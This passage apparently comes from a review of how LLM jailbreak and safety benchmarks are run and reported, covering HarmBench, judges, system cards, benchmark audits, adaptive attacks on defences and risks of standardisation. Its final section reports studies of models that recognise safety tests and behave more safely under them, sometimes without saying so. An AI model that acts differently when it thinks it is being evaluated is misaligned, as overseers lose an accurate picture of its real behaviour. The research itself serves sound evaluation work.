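Beyer and colleagues write that researchers still build many new attacks in their own code, although HarmBench, JailbreakBench and *AdversariaLLM* offer shared implementations. *AdversariaLLM* likewise describes the uptake of earlier frameworks as limited. The two groups overlap, so these statements aren't independent. Neither statement is based on a count of papers, and both groups have their own framework to promote.

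They also give few relevant examples. Beyer and colleagues cite two attack papers, from 2024 and 2025. *AdversariaLLM* cites four, but two of those introduced GCG and PAIR in 2023, before HarmBench and JailbreakBench existed.

The claim is still probably right. Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks to run in one program, and official code was available for 22 of them. So researchers in this field often publish their code, but rarely in a form that others can run in a common tool.

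Beyer and colleagues explain this from their own experience with existing frameworks, which they find inflexible, unreliable and too complicated. A framework that supports many models usually hides the differences between them, such as their chat templates and special tokens, behind a single interface. This saves work but makes errors harder to trace. A researcher with a suspiciously low ASR has to search through several layers of somebody else's code to find, say, a missing space token, whereas they might find it in an afternoon in a short script of their own.

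Earlier frameworks also lacked features that some researchers needed. *AdversariaLLM* compares itself with four of them, including HarmBench and the software released with StrongREJECT. According to the paper, none of the four could test for overrefusal, attack the numerical vectors that represent text inside a model, or estimate from many sampled answers how often a model gives a harmful one. Researchers who needed any of these features had good reason to write new code.

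Beyer and colleagues also mention maintenance. Somebody has to update the framework for each new model family's template and special tokens, and universities give little credit for that work. Researchers know this, so they are reluctant to build their method into a tool that its makers may abandon in a year.

*AdversariaLLM* expects judging to be the easiest part to unify, so its package of judges, JudgeZoo, also works separately. That seems plausible, because a judge needs only the request and the answer and doesn't have to fit the attack's code. But the judging practices that Beyer and colleagues describe are still far from unified. Some papers train their own classifier, others use HarmBench's or StrongREJECT's, and others write new instructions for a general-purpose model. Some don't specify how they judged the answers.

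### Six studies from 2026

Six of the 2026 studies discussed in earlier sections give a rough idea of more recent practice. All six scored answers to requests from public datasets. They are a convenience sample, and their protocols are probably more careful than average, because most of the studies are about measurement and none simply proposes a new attack or defence.

| Study | Requests | Judge |
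|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | keyword matching, a classifier, and Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT rubric |
| Fang and colleagues | AdvBench | GPT-4o |
| *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* | 159 from HarmBench | two judges |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | 100 from HarmBench | people, StrongREJECT's judge and four others |
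| Zhang | 400 from HarmBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 12 versions of its instructions |
| Maple and colleagues | 264 from AILuminate | a private group of models |

Five of the six studies drew on AdvBench or HarmBench, so researchers do share prompts. But the three that used HarmBench tested 159, 100 and 400 of its prompts, and no two of the six used both the same set of prompts and the same judge. The studies also handled technical settings such as numerical precision differently.

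The 50 AdvBench requests and the 159 from HarmBench came from earlier papers, and nobody designed either list as an official dev split. Researchers seem to have adopted them because an influential paper had used them and they were small enough to be practical. A benchmark's creators could encourage the same kind of adoption by releasing a good small list with the benchmark.

### Which public datasets do developers report?

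Röttger and colleagues examined what developers published when they released their models. They started from the top 50 entries as of 25 July 2024 on LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Those entries belonged to 29 model releases, and developers gave at least some quantitative safety results for 16 of them.

Thirteen of the 16 included at least one open dataset, which anybody can download. Eleven included data that the developer didn't disclose. For the other three models, Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 2 and Microsoft's Phi 3, the developers reported results only on their own private safety data.

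Across all 29 releases, developers used 14 open safety datasets, and six of those appeared only once. The table shows the five most popular.

| Dataset | Subject | Releases (of 29) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | repeating common falsehoods | 8 |
| BBQ | social bias in answers to questions | 6 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | answers to people trying to provoke harmful output | 3 |
| ToxiGen | toxic text completions | 3 |
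| RealToxicityPrompts | toxic text completions | 3 |

The top two benchmarks don't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and developers often present TruthfulQA as a test of ability. No dataset of harmful requests appeared in more than three of the 29 releases. In mid-2024, a buyer comparing the leading models on refusal would have found almost no results on the same benchmarks.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers use only a small fraction of the available datasets. The figure is 14 of 144, or about 10%, but this slightly understates use at the time. The catalogue runs to December 2024, five months after the leaderboard snapshot, and 59 of its datasets date from that year. The share would be about 16% of the 85 datasets from before 2024. The catalogue also covers bias, moral values and chat moderation, and no developer needs all 144 datasets. The lack of overlap between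 developers is a more serious problem than the low share.

Benchmark suites, which combine many datasets, also differed in which safety datasets they included. Röttger and colleagues looked at nine popular suites and found that they used 26 open safety datasets, 17 of which appeared in only one suite each. TruthfulQA was in four suites, and five other datasets, including Röttger's own XSTest, were in three each.

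They recommend common standards for dataset quality and a shared way of running the tests. They suggest adapting the Evaluation Harness, a program from the research group EleutherAI that many people already use to test models' abilities. They think this would help developers and users run the same safety tests and get reproducible results.

### An audit of about 102,000 results

The largest study of how people report test results is more recent, but it covers all language model benchmarks, not just safety benchmarks. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a system that collects published results and flags missing information. By 4 June 2026 it held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Thirty organisations had contributed these results, some converted automatically from common testing software and others copied from public leaderboards.

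The study first checked whether results were reported with enough detail for someone else to rerun the test. For an ordinary benchmark, it required only the temperature and the maximum answer length. For tests of AI agents, it also required the evaluation plan and its limits. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required setting.

The length limit was missing from 95.6% of the combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. Safety results can depend heavily on both settings.

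A result can pass the check without any record of the random seed, hardware, chat template, system prompt or precision of the weights, so many of the 1,763 combinations that passed would still be hard to reproduce.

In another way it may be too harsh, because the system can assess only what reached its database. If a developer gave the temperature in a paragraph of a long report, and the person or program that copied the score left it out, the result would count as incomplete. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their database doesn't include all public results, and that the missing ones probably differ from those it includes. The 96.5% is good evidence about the scores that people find on leaderboards and in databases, but weaker evidence about what the original reports contain.

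The same caution applies to their comparison of developers with outsiders. The database had results from both for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average, equivalent to both settings for about 30 of the 180. Outsiders often use standard software that records settings automatically, which may explain part of the gap.

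### Why the median benchmark fills three fields out of 28

The audit also scored each benchmark's documentation on 28 fields, including purpose, scoring rules and known limitations. The median score was 10.7%, or three of the 28 fields.

Most of the 28 fields behind this figure come from benchmark cards, which are summaries that a language model writes from a benchmark's paper and online files. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card, so the figure doesn't mean that a typical benchmark's creators left 25 questions unanswered. Among the benchmarks used to test OpenAI's GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% and those without scored 11%.

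Two thirds of the benchmarks had no card, so the median score of 10.7% fell within that group. Even a benchmark with an excellent paper would score about 11% if the system hadn't yet made a card for it. The median therefore depends mostly on how many benchmarks the automatic summaries cover, and it would jump if they covered another 110 or so. It shouldn't be cited as a measure of how carefully people document their benchmarks.

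But Reuel and colleagues have a point that readers who find a score in a database usually get little help interpreting it, even if a paper elsewhere explains it.

### Few results have a second source

For 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, the results came from only one party. Readers can compare results from different parties for the remaining 900 or so.

Reuel and colleagues report that the parties disagreed by more than 5% in 7.2% of the combinations with several parties, and in 51.9% of the cases in which different organisations had reported the same metric. They call the two figures equivalent, but the figures have different denominators. In most of the roughly 900 combinations, the parties probably had no metric in common, so their scores could not be compared. The second figure covers only cases where comparison was possible, but there were just 181 of these,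 of which 94 exceeded the threshold.

Some of these disagreements are large. Three organisations gave GPT-5 scores between 84.7% and 98.9% on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%, but Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so they may not have tested the same model. The audit's threshold also doesn't account for random variation, so on a benchmark with 100 prompts, six differing verdicts are enough to cross it.

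Only 0.8% of combinations for safety benchmarks had results from the developer alone, compared with 15.1% for tests of AI agents and 12.5% for general benchmarks. This is encouraging because outsiders have less reason to make a model look good. But a combination reported by one outsider also counts as independent, so the low figure doesn't mean that two parties have checked the same result.

The figure is probably low because the database includes results from Stanford's HELM leaderboards, which include HELM Safety, and because developers' own safety tests often use private prompts, which can't appear in a database of shared benchmarks.

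### System cards

Developers now publish most of their own safety results in system cards, long documents that accompany a new model. For example, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, gives results on what Anthropic calls "our standard evaluations", which cover its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias and integrity. Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses to single harmful requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on tracking and surveillance.

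All of these comparisons are between Anthropic's own models. A private set of prompts works well for this, provided that both models are tested on the same version. Anthropic also accounts for uncertainty at least sometimes. It describes a slightly lower score on election integrity as within the margin of error, the kind of statement Beyer and colleagues want to see more often.

The private tests change over time. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, Anthropic updated its set of conversations about tracking and surveillance to keep up with new kinds of misuse. This is good practice for finding current weaknesses, but readers can't safely compare scores in that category between cards published before and after the change. Outsiders also can't rerun the old models on the new conversations, which are private.

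System cards also mix results for a bare model with results for a finished product. In tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. For Opus 5.5, it tested agents without the extra safeguards it applies in production. Both kinds of test are useful, but a comparison between companies would have to use the same kind for each.

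OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same month as Opus 5.5 and also relied on its own tests for important claims. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This 32.5-point gap would be statistically significant even with only 30 independent prompts per model, so sample size is unlikely to be the problem.

The origin of the prompts matters more. OpenAI says it is confident in Astra's robustness because of offline tests and a programme in which people inside and outside the company look for jailbreaks, which OpenAI then fixes. If some of the test prompts had originally worked against Sol, Sol would almost inevitably do badly on them. A common set of prompts from a third party would avoid this. Without one, Anthropic's and OpenAI's headline figures for September 2026 don't show whose model is harder to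 misuse.

OpenAI does correct its documentation in public. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a change log, and six days after publication the company added details about which alignment tests it had built after training the model. It also added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. A similar log would be useful in most research papers.

### Public benchmarks inside system cards

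Beyer and colleagues point out that even leading companies with large internal datasets use public benchmarks to compare their results with academic work. For example, OpenAI used StrongREJECT and XSTest for o1, and Röttger and colleagues found XSTest in the documentation for Claude 3.5.

OpenAI again reported results under the StrongREJECT name for GPT-5.2. Its system card gave GPT-5.2 Instant a score of 0.878, down from 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant, according to *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*, a blog post by Promptfoo, which makes testing software. If both scores are shares of StrongREJECT's 313 requests, the drop is far too large to be chance. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a result that makes its newer model look worse.

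But the benchmark's name doesn't show exactly what OpenAI measured. A developer could use StrongREJECT's requests with its own judge, or the rubric with its own requests. For o1, OpenAI reported goodness@0.1 instead of a plain attack success rate. Two scores labelled "StrongREJECT" may therefore come from different requests, judges and metrics.

The review by Röttger and colleagues covers 2024 releases from Google and the Chinese developer Alibaba. Google tested Gemma 2, a model with downloadable weights, on seven open safety datasets, which is more than we would expect from how often developers used any single dataset. Alibaba reported only private safety data for Qwen 2. One release from each company is too little to generalise from, and both are now old. Outsiders have since run the same tests on American and Chinese models, for example in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL,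 Doubao 1.8* (2026).

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues criticise recent system cards from some of the largest developers for containing very little about why the developers chose their benchmarks, or whether they ran others without reporting them. When developers do give a reason, it is mostly that a benchmark is popular.

Leaving tests unreported can make a chance result look like a real improvement in safety. Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as the old one, and its developer compares them on ten independent benchmarks. At the usual 5% threshold, each benchmark has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck. The chance of at least one such result is $1-0.975^{10}$, or about 22%, and with 20 benchmarks it is about 40%. A reader who sees only the significant result can't correct for the other tests.

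Each company is at least fairly consistent from one model to the next. Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 again has chapters on safeguards and harmlessness and on agentic safety, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This makes it easier to follow one company's models over time, but not to compare models from different companies.

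Developers have reasonable grounds for using private tests. They disagree about which requests a model should refuse, and Anthropic's tests of its own usage policy measure violations of that policy more directly than AdvBench could. Internal datasets can also be larger than public ones. A company could use private tests for its own rules and also follow one public protocol exactly, so that its results can be compared with those of other developers.

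### AILuminate, Inspect and HELM

Inspect is a free program from the UK's AI Security Institute for running tests on language models. The best evidence of its use is indirect. The database behind the audit by Reuel and colleagues has converters for results from three major testing programs, Inspect, HELM and EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness. The Inspect converter suggests that people use the program, but it doesn't show how many safety papers or developers rely on it.

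Inspect can log a test's prompts, answers, scores and settings, which would fill many of the gaps that the audit found. But users still choose the benchmark, attack and judge, so two teams could both use Inspect without following the same safety protocol or producing comparable results.

MLCommons goes further with AILuminate, which also fixes the prompts and the judges. The clearest documented use is by MLCommons itself, which built its jailbreak benchmark from AILuminate's public practice prompts. Beyer and colleagues welcome AILuminate for its size but used HarmBench prompts in their own experiments.

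HELM Safety is probably the best example of a protocol that people follow in full. Stewart and colleagues could analyse its results for 81 models together because one team had chosen the datasets and judges and applied them to every model. Developers did not have to agree to use the same settings. RobustBench's organisers likewise ran the standard tests themselves.

Jailbreaks are harder to test centrally than fixed prompts. HELM Safety's refusal datasets mostly contain fixed prompts, so testing another model takes little computing. A leaderboard for attacks such as GCG would have to run a new search for each request on each model, and the organisers would need the model's weights. If a company kept its weights private, the organisers could use only attacks that work through the ordinary interface.

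### Why individual researchers have little reason to change

A shared protocol mostly benefits later researchers. Researchers who test on a full benchmark and adapt their attack to a common framework spend extra weeks and computing time, and their own papers may look worse as a result.

Luck affects the results of a small test more than those of a large one. Suppose a defence has a true ASR of 15%. On 40 independent prompts, it has about a 5% chance of scoring 5% or less, which would look like a major improvement. On HarmBench's 320 text test prompts, the chance is less than one in a million. If 20 groups each tested such a defence on their own 40 prompts, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one could report an ASR of 5% or less. Conferences prefer striking results, so that group would be the most likely to get its paper accepted, even though it had not cheated.

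Beyer and colleagues want reviewers and conference organisers to enforce good practice, because they don't expect it to spread by itself. They note that some conferences, including NeurIPS and ICLR, have begun to do this, and they cite 2023 guidelines from both. They want such guidelines to become more common and more prominent.

General guidelines haven't been enough so far. They already existed when the 40-prompt study by Xhonneux and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS. The paper disclosed its subset, so it would have satisfied a rule that authors document their choices, but disclosure alone doesn't make its result comparable with those of other papers.

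Beyer and colleagues call for mandatory guidelines specific to the subfield because, they argue, authors take general recommendations less seriously, particularly when those are unrealistic or irrelevant to their work. Instead of a general question about whether a paper describes its experimental settings, a form for jailbreak papers could have authors state whether the attack success rate counts one attempt or many, which judge produced it, how many answers a person checked, and the overrefusal rate. Authors who had planned for these questions could answer them in a few minutes, and reviewers could see at once which ones were left blank.

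Reuel and colleagues write that documentation forms have never been widely adopted, because filling them in by hand takes effort and often duplicates work that authors have already done. Their remedy is to extract the information automatically and show readers what is missing, without grades or penalties. This takes far less effort from authors, but it can't recover a setting that nobody recorded, and a developer who doesn't mind an incomplete entry has no reason to fix it.

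Carro and colleagues have written a protocol in which evaluators register their goals, design and plan before running a test, and explain any later changes. Their precedent is medicine, where most jurisdictions require researchers to register the methods and analysis plan of a clinical trial in advance. Journals and funders in psychology and physics have also begun to require or reward registration. Carro and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that registration tends to reduce false positives.

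Registering a plan in advance would stop a team from picking its subset after seeing which prompts suited its method, or from dropping a judge without saying so because the results were unfavourable. Shared prompts would still be needed to make results comparable, because two teams could register different subsets of HarmBench and follow their plans exactly. Registration also takes very little computing, so poorly funded groups could adopt it first. In June 2026, none of the benchmarks in the audit had a link to a registered plan, but the field for that link was part of the audit's own new scheme, so few people could have known to fill it in.

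Governments could create stronger incentives for developers than a conference can. Besides the EU's Code of Practice, Carro and colleagues mention safety assessment requirements for generative AI developers, published by a Chinese national standards committee. Unless such rules specify the prompts and the judge, companies can meet them with their own prompts and judges, which Anthropic and OpenAI largely use now.

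Academic reviewers can tell from a paper whether it used the full dataset and reported an interval, but they can't detect a misplaced space token or a faulty filter without running the code. Few reviewers have the time, and rerunning an attack such as GCG on a full test set can take days. To enforce the technical rules, a conference would need to spot-check a few prompts per paper or pay somebody to do it.

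## What could standardisation make worse?

If every jailbreak paper followed one protocol, results would be much easier to compare. But researchers and developers would know in advance exactly what they had to pass, and a flaw in the protocol would affect every paper. Most of these risks have a workable remedy, although nobody has found a good one for models that recognise when they are being tested.

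### Training to the test

A developer can improve its score on a public benchmark without making its model any safer. Maple and colleagues warn that developers can train a model on open prompts, or train it to give answers that an open judge rates as safe. A single standard would make this problem worse, because a trick that worked on it would raise the model's scores everywhere the standard was used, whereas a trick that works on one benchmark gains little on others while papers use many different prompts and judges.

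A judge can also stop being useful without any cheating. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparison of five benchmarks on 13 open models, the judge for ForbiddenQuestions, a small language model called ChatGLM2-6B, marked 97.4% of the answers to that benchmark's prompts as unsafe. JailbreakBench's judge marked only about 12% of the same answers as unsafe. If researchers had standardised on ChatGLM2-6B, they could hardly have told these models apart. A protocol therefore needs version numbers and regular checks of the judge against human labels.

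The best evidence against the worry about overfitting comes from ImageNet, the collection of labelled photos on which image-recognition researchers competed for years. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing models on newly collected photos. Models that did better on the old photos generally did better on the new ones too, and in one comparison none of the 13 top-ranked models moved by more than one place. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, which could suggest that the models had adapted to peculiarities of the old test, but the paper doesn't attribute the drop to overfitting.

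This is less reassuring for jailbreak defences because researchers often train them on the same kinds of prompts and target phrases that the benchmark uses, whereas ImageNet researchers kept the test images out of training. Regularly replacing hidden prompts would help, as long as the new ones differ in more than wording.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A real attacker can try things that aren't on a benchmark's list. The highest attack success rate (ASR) among the listed attacks is therefore only a lower limit on what the attacker could achieve:

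$$\max_{a\,\in\,\text{fixed list}} \mathrm{ASR}(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\,\in\,\text{all attacks}} \mathrm{ASR}(a)$$

A defence's inventors can widen the gap between the two, even by accident, if they design the defence around the listed attacks.

Athalye and colleagues broke most of the image-recognition defences they examined. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 LLM defences and reached success rates above 90% against most of them, although the originally reported rates were mostly near zero. They consider LLM defences to be tested less well than image classifiers were a decade earlier. Most papers either reuse a fixed list of old jailbreaks or run a general attack without adjusting it to the defence.

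Rules that make a common test fair can add to the problem. MLCommons won't test a model that it used to build or tune its attacks, because those attacks would put that model at a disadvantage. As a result, only one model in its jailbreak benchmark faced an attack tuned to it, and that happened by accident. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that attacks tuned on one model don't always work well on others.

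Adaptive tests can't replace a standard, though. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original evaluation, so they warn that their success rates aren't necessarily comparable between defences. Results also depend on the attacker's skill. A sensible arrangement is to run the standard attacks first, reject any defence that fails them, and require an adaptive test of the rest. Similarly, RobustBench ran fixed attacks on every image classifier entered and invited outsiders to find better ones.

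A protocol can still specify parts of the adaptive test, such as the attacker's access to the model and how people check each success. How much computing power the attacker gets should depend on the claim being tested. Beyer and colleagues want equal effort when researchers compare two attacks, which is right for that purpose. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, because a defence that fails after 24 hours on a cluster of processors isn't secure. Researchers who claim that their defence works should test it against this stronger attacker.

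### Checking a secret test

Keeping a test secret protects it from overfitting but makes it hard to check. MLCommons publishes each model's overall grade and Resilience Gap, its scoring rules and the judge's measured error rates. It also publishes results by type of harm and type of attack, pooled across models. It withholds the names of the attacks, the rewritten prompts, the code and the detailed settings, as well as the judge's component models, instructions and decision thresholds.

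Outsiders can check the published arithmetic and the logic of the scoring rules. They can also send prompts from AILuminate's public practice set to the same open models and score the answers by the published rules. But they can't rerun the attacks. If a model gets a surprising Resilience Gap, they can't tell whether the cause is the model, a badly rewritten prompt or the judge.

MLCommons reserves the full records, including every prompt and answer, for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. An auditor could rescore the answers or look for faulty prompts. Maple and colleagues report that the reviews so far include a member organisation's review of the attack code. That review is useful, but one by an auditor with no stake in the benchmark would be more convincing.

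Secrecy also restricts which models MLCommons can test. It left closed models out of version 1.0 partly because it couldn't control what their developers would do with the prompts and partly because some developers' terms may forbid such tests. Buyers therefore can't use the results to compare the leading commercial chatbots.

Secrecy is no longer needed to prevent overfitting once MLCommons retires a set of prompts, but the risk of misuse lasts as long as the attacks work. MLCommons took all its attacks from existing research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so an attacker would probably learn little from their names alone, but could find the tuned settings and finished prompts more useful. MLCommons could therefore publish the names of the attacks when each edition is over and continue to restrict access to the prompts.

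For now, a fully open benchmark such as JailbreakBench is better for research papers, because other researchers need to reproduce the results. Comparisons of commercial products are better done with a hidden benchmark, since the products' developers have more to gain from training on the test questions.

### When identical settings aren't fair

A test that gives every model the same prompt and settings may measure how well they suit each model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore wants every model's answers to be scored the same way, but lets how those answers are generated depend on the aim of the test.

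Khan and Hadfield-Menell give some support for prioritising scoring. The standard deviation of a model's rate of unsafe answers was typically 15.5 percentage points when they changed the scoring method but kept the prompts, and 9.9 points when they changed the prompts but kept the scoring method. Scoring mattered more for eight of the 13 models, but they call the comparison suggestive because their sample is small.

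Safeguards outside the model make identical generation even harder to define. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes this difficulty in evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. When its safeguards flagged a prompt, evaluators using the API got a refusal. They could count this as a failure or have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded such a switch on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Either choice is reasonable, but switching models means the score measures a product that combines two models rather than Claude Fable 5 alone.

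In safety tests, an evaluator estimating what ordinary users will see should leave each model's normal system prompt and safeguards in place, even though these differ between models. To estimate what a determined attacker could get, the evaluator should adapt the attack to each model within a common budget. The Network also asks evaluators to document whether safeguards were on and to justify that choice, which would prevent readers from confusing the two kinds of result.

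### Does the noise matter?

Beyer and colleagues concede that machine learning, including image generation, has often advanced despite flawed measurements. The most direct evidence comes from *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024), which examined whether ImageNet's particular pictures had determined which models looked best.

Researchers built a dataset the size of ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures in each of 1,000 classes, but made it as different from ImageNet as they could. They chose unrelated classes and selected web pictures by their captions, without any human labelling, so many labels were wrong. They then trained nine well-known model designs on it from scratch. The best reached only about 60% accuracy, compared with 85% on ImageNet, but all nine ranked in the same order on both datasets. If the orders were random, the chance of a match would be one in 362,880. The relative gains also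 matched, with the best design about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet, the oldest, on both datasets.

The result doesn't hold for every dataset. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) trained 500 randomly chosen CNN designs on several datasets. Designs that did well on ImageNet also did well on pictures of insects but tended to do worse on the Powerline dataset.

*ImageNot* is also better evidence for tolerating poor data than for tolerating inconsistent methods. The ranking of designs held on a different dataset under a strict common protocol, in which Salaudeen and Hardt adjusted the same few settings for every design and gave each an equal budget for tuning and training. Safety researchers could likewise fix the procedure and budget for choosing settings but let the settings differ between models.

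In the closest equivalent study for safety, Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked 13 models under 20 combinations of prompts and scoring methods. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models whose ability to refuse had been removed were always among the four least safe. The models in the middle moved much more, and one adapted for finance spanned nine places. So even a noisy benchmark can identify a very safe or very unsafe model, but it can't reliably order the ones in between.

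Safety benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, agree even less. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked 12 models on four benchmarks, and the rankings agreed no better than chance (Kendall's W was 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings). But the benchmarks covered different risks, such as misuse by the user and hidden instructions from a third party. The low agreement therefore doesn't conflict with the result of *ImageNot*, which changed the pictures but kept the task.

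Noise has also produced a false pattern. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), models that refused harmful tasks more often appeared to be worse at recognising harmless agent behaviour when the comparison covered seven models (rank correlation −0.64), but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. A developer who had accepted the seven-model result might have given up some safety to fix a trade-off that probably didn't exist.

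Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending their result to other uses of benchmarks. Image-recognition accuracy is an average over ordinary pictures, so a few strange failures hardly affect it. An attacker looks for those failures and can reuse any that works. A defence could therefore have the best average score on every dataset and still be useless against an attacker who knows its weak spot.

### Models that recognise the test

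Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a request looks like a test. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found such remarks in 12.6% to 51.8% of responses, depending on the model and the benchmark. The benchmarks included StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench. If a model behaves more safely when it recognises a test, its score is too good, and adding prompts doesn't help. With $n$ prompts, a measured rate $p$ and a bias of $b$, the typical error is

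$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+b^2}$$

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 15% of real requests but only 10% of test prompts. With 100 prompts, the typical error is 5.8 percentage points. With 10,000 prompts, the error is still 5.0 points, although the confidence interval is ten times narrower.

It is harder to establish whether models do behave more safely for this reason. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, sent 200 HarmBench requests to 35 open models. Telling the models that a grader would assess the answer lowered the average share of compliant answers from 18.0% to 13.2%, but telling them instead that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. The models may have become more careful because the prompt stressed that the answer mattered. The original requests may also have looked like a test, so the experiment has no reliable measure of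 how the models behave outside one.

To look for a cause inside the models, Feng and colleagues identified the 5,000 neurons (small units of the network) whose activity changed most when a model remarked on a test, and held them at their usual level. The remarks almost disappeared, and one model, QwQ-32B, also refused fewer requests. This lower refusal rate is not a reliable measure of the model's real behaviour, because the intervention also removed some of its ordinary caution. About half of the drop arose because the same neurons contribute directly to refusal, while the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of it.

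Models differ widely in how often they recognise tests, so the resulting bias could change their ranking. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research measured how often models recognised a test and adjusted their answers, and found rates of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The test used fictional scenarios that threatened the model's goals or continued operation, so the rates may differ for plain harmful requests.

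Standardisation could make tests easier for models to recognise. Nayan and colleagues had models distinguish test conversations from real ones, and scored the models on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676. When the researchers rewrote some real requests in a benchmark format and some test requests in casual language, its score fell to 0.508. The model had mostly been recognising the format, and a uniform standard would provide that clue.

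Repetition probably has a similar effect. Anthropic did not report full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, explaining that the set consisted of many similar variants of three scenarios and that the model often remarked that they were tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because such remarks were so common.

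One remedy is to make tests more realistic. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has built a tool that simulates the conditions in which people use a model. Evaluators can also vary the format and wording of the prompts while keeping the scoring fixed, though this makes results somewhat less comparable. The Network recommends reporting any remarks the model makes about being tested alongside its score.

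Counting a model's remarks about being tested can miss differences in how it behaves in tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add harmless labels to their code more often when a task looked like a test. They then removed every detected remark about testing from one model's reasoning, and it still used the labels 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65 points.

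Studying models' internal workings isn't yet a dependable alternative to relying on their answers, though Beyer and colleagues suggest it may become necessary. Heidari and colleagues found an internal signal in six open models that distinguished test prompts from real conversations, but it barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. The study didn't establish which of these two measures, if either, shows how much a safety score needs correcting.
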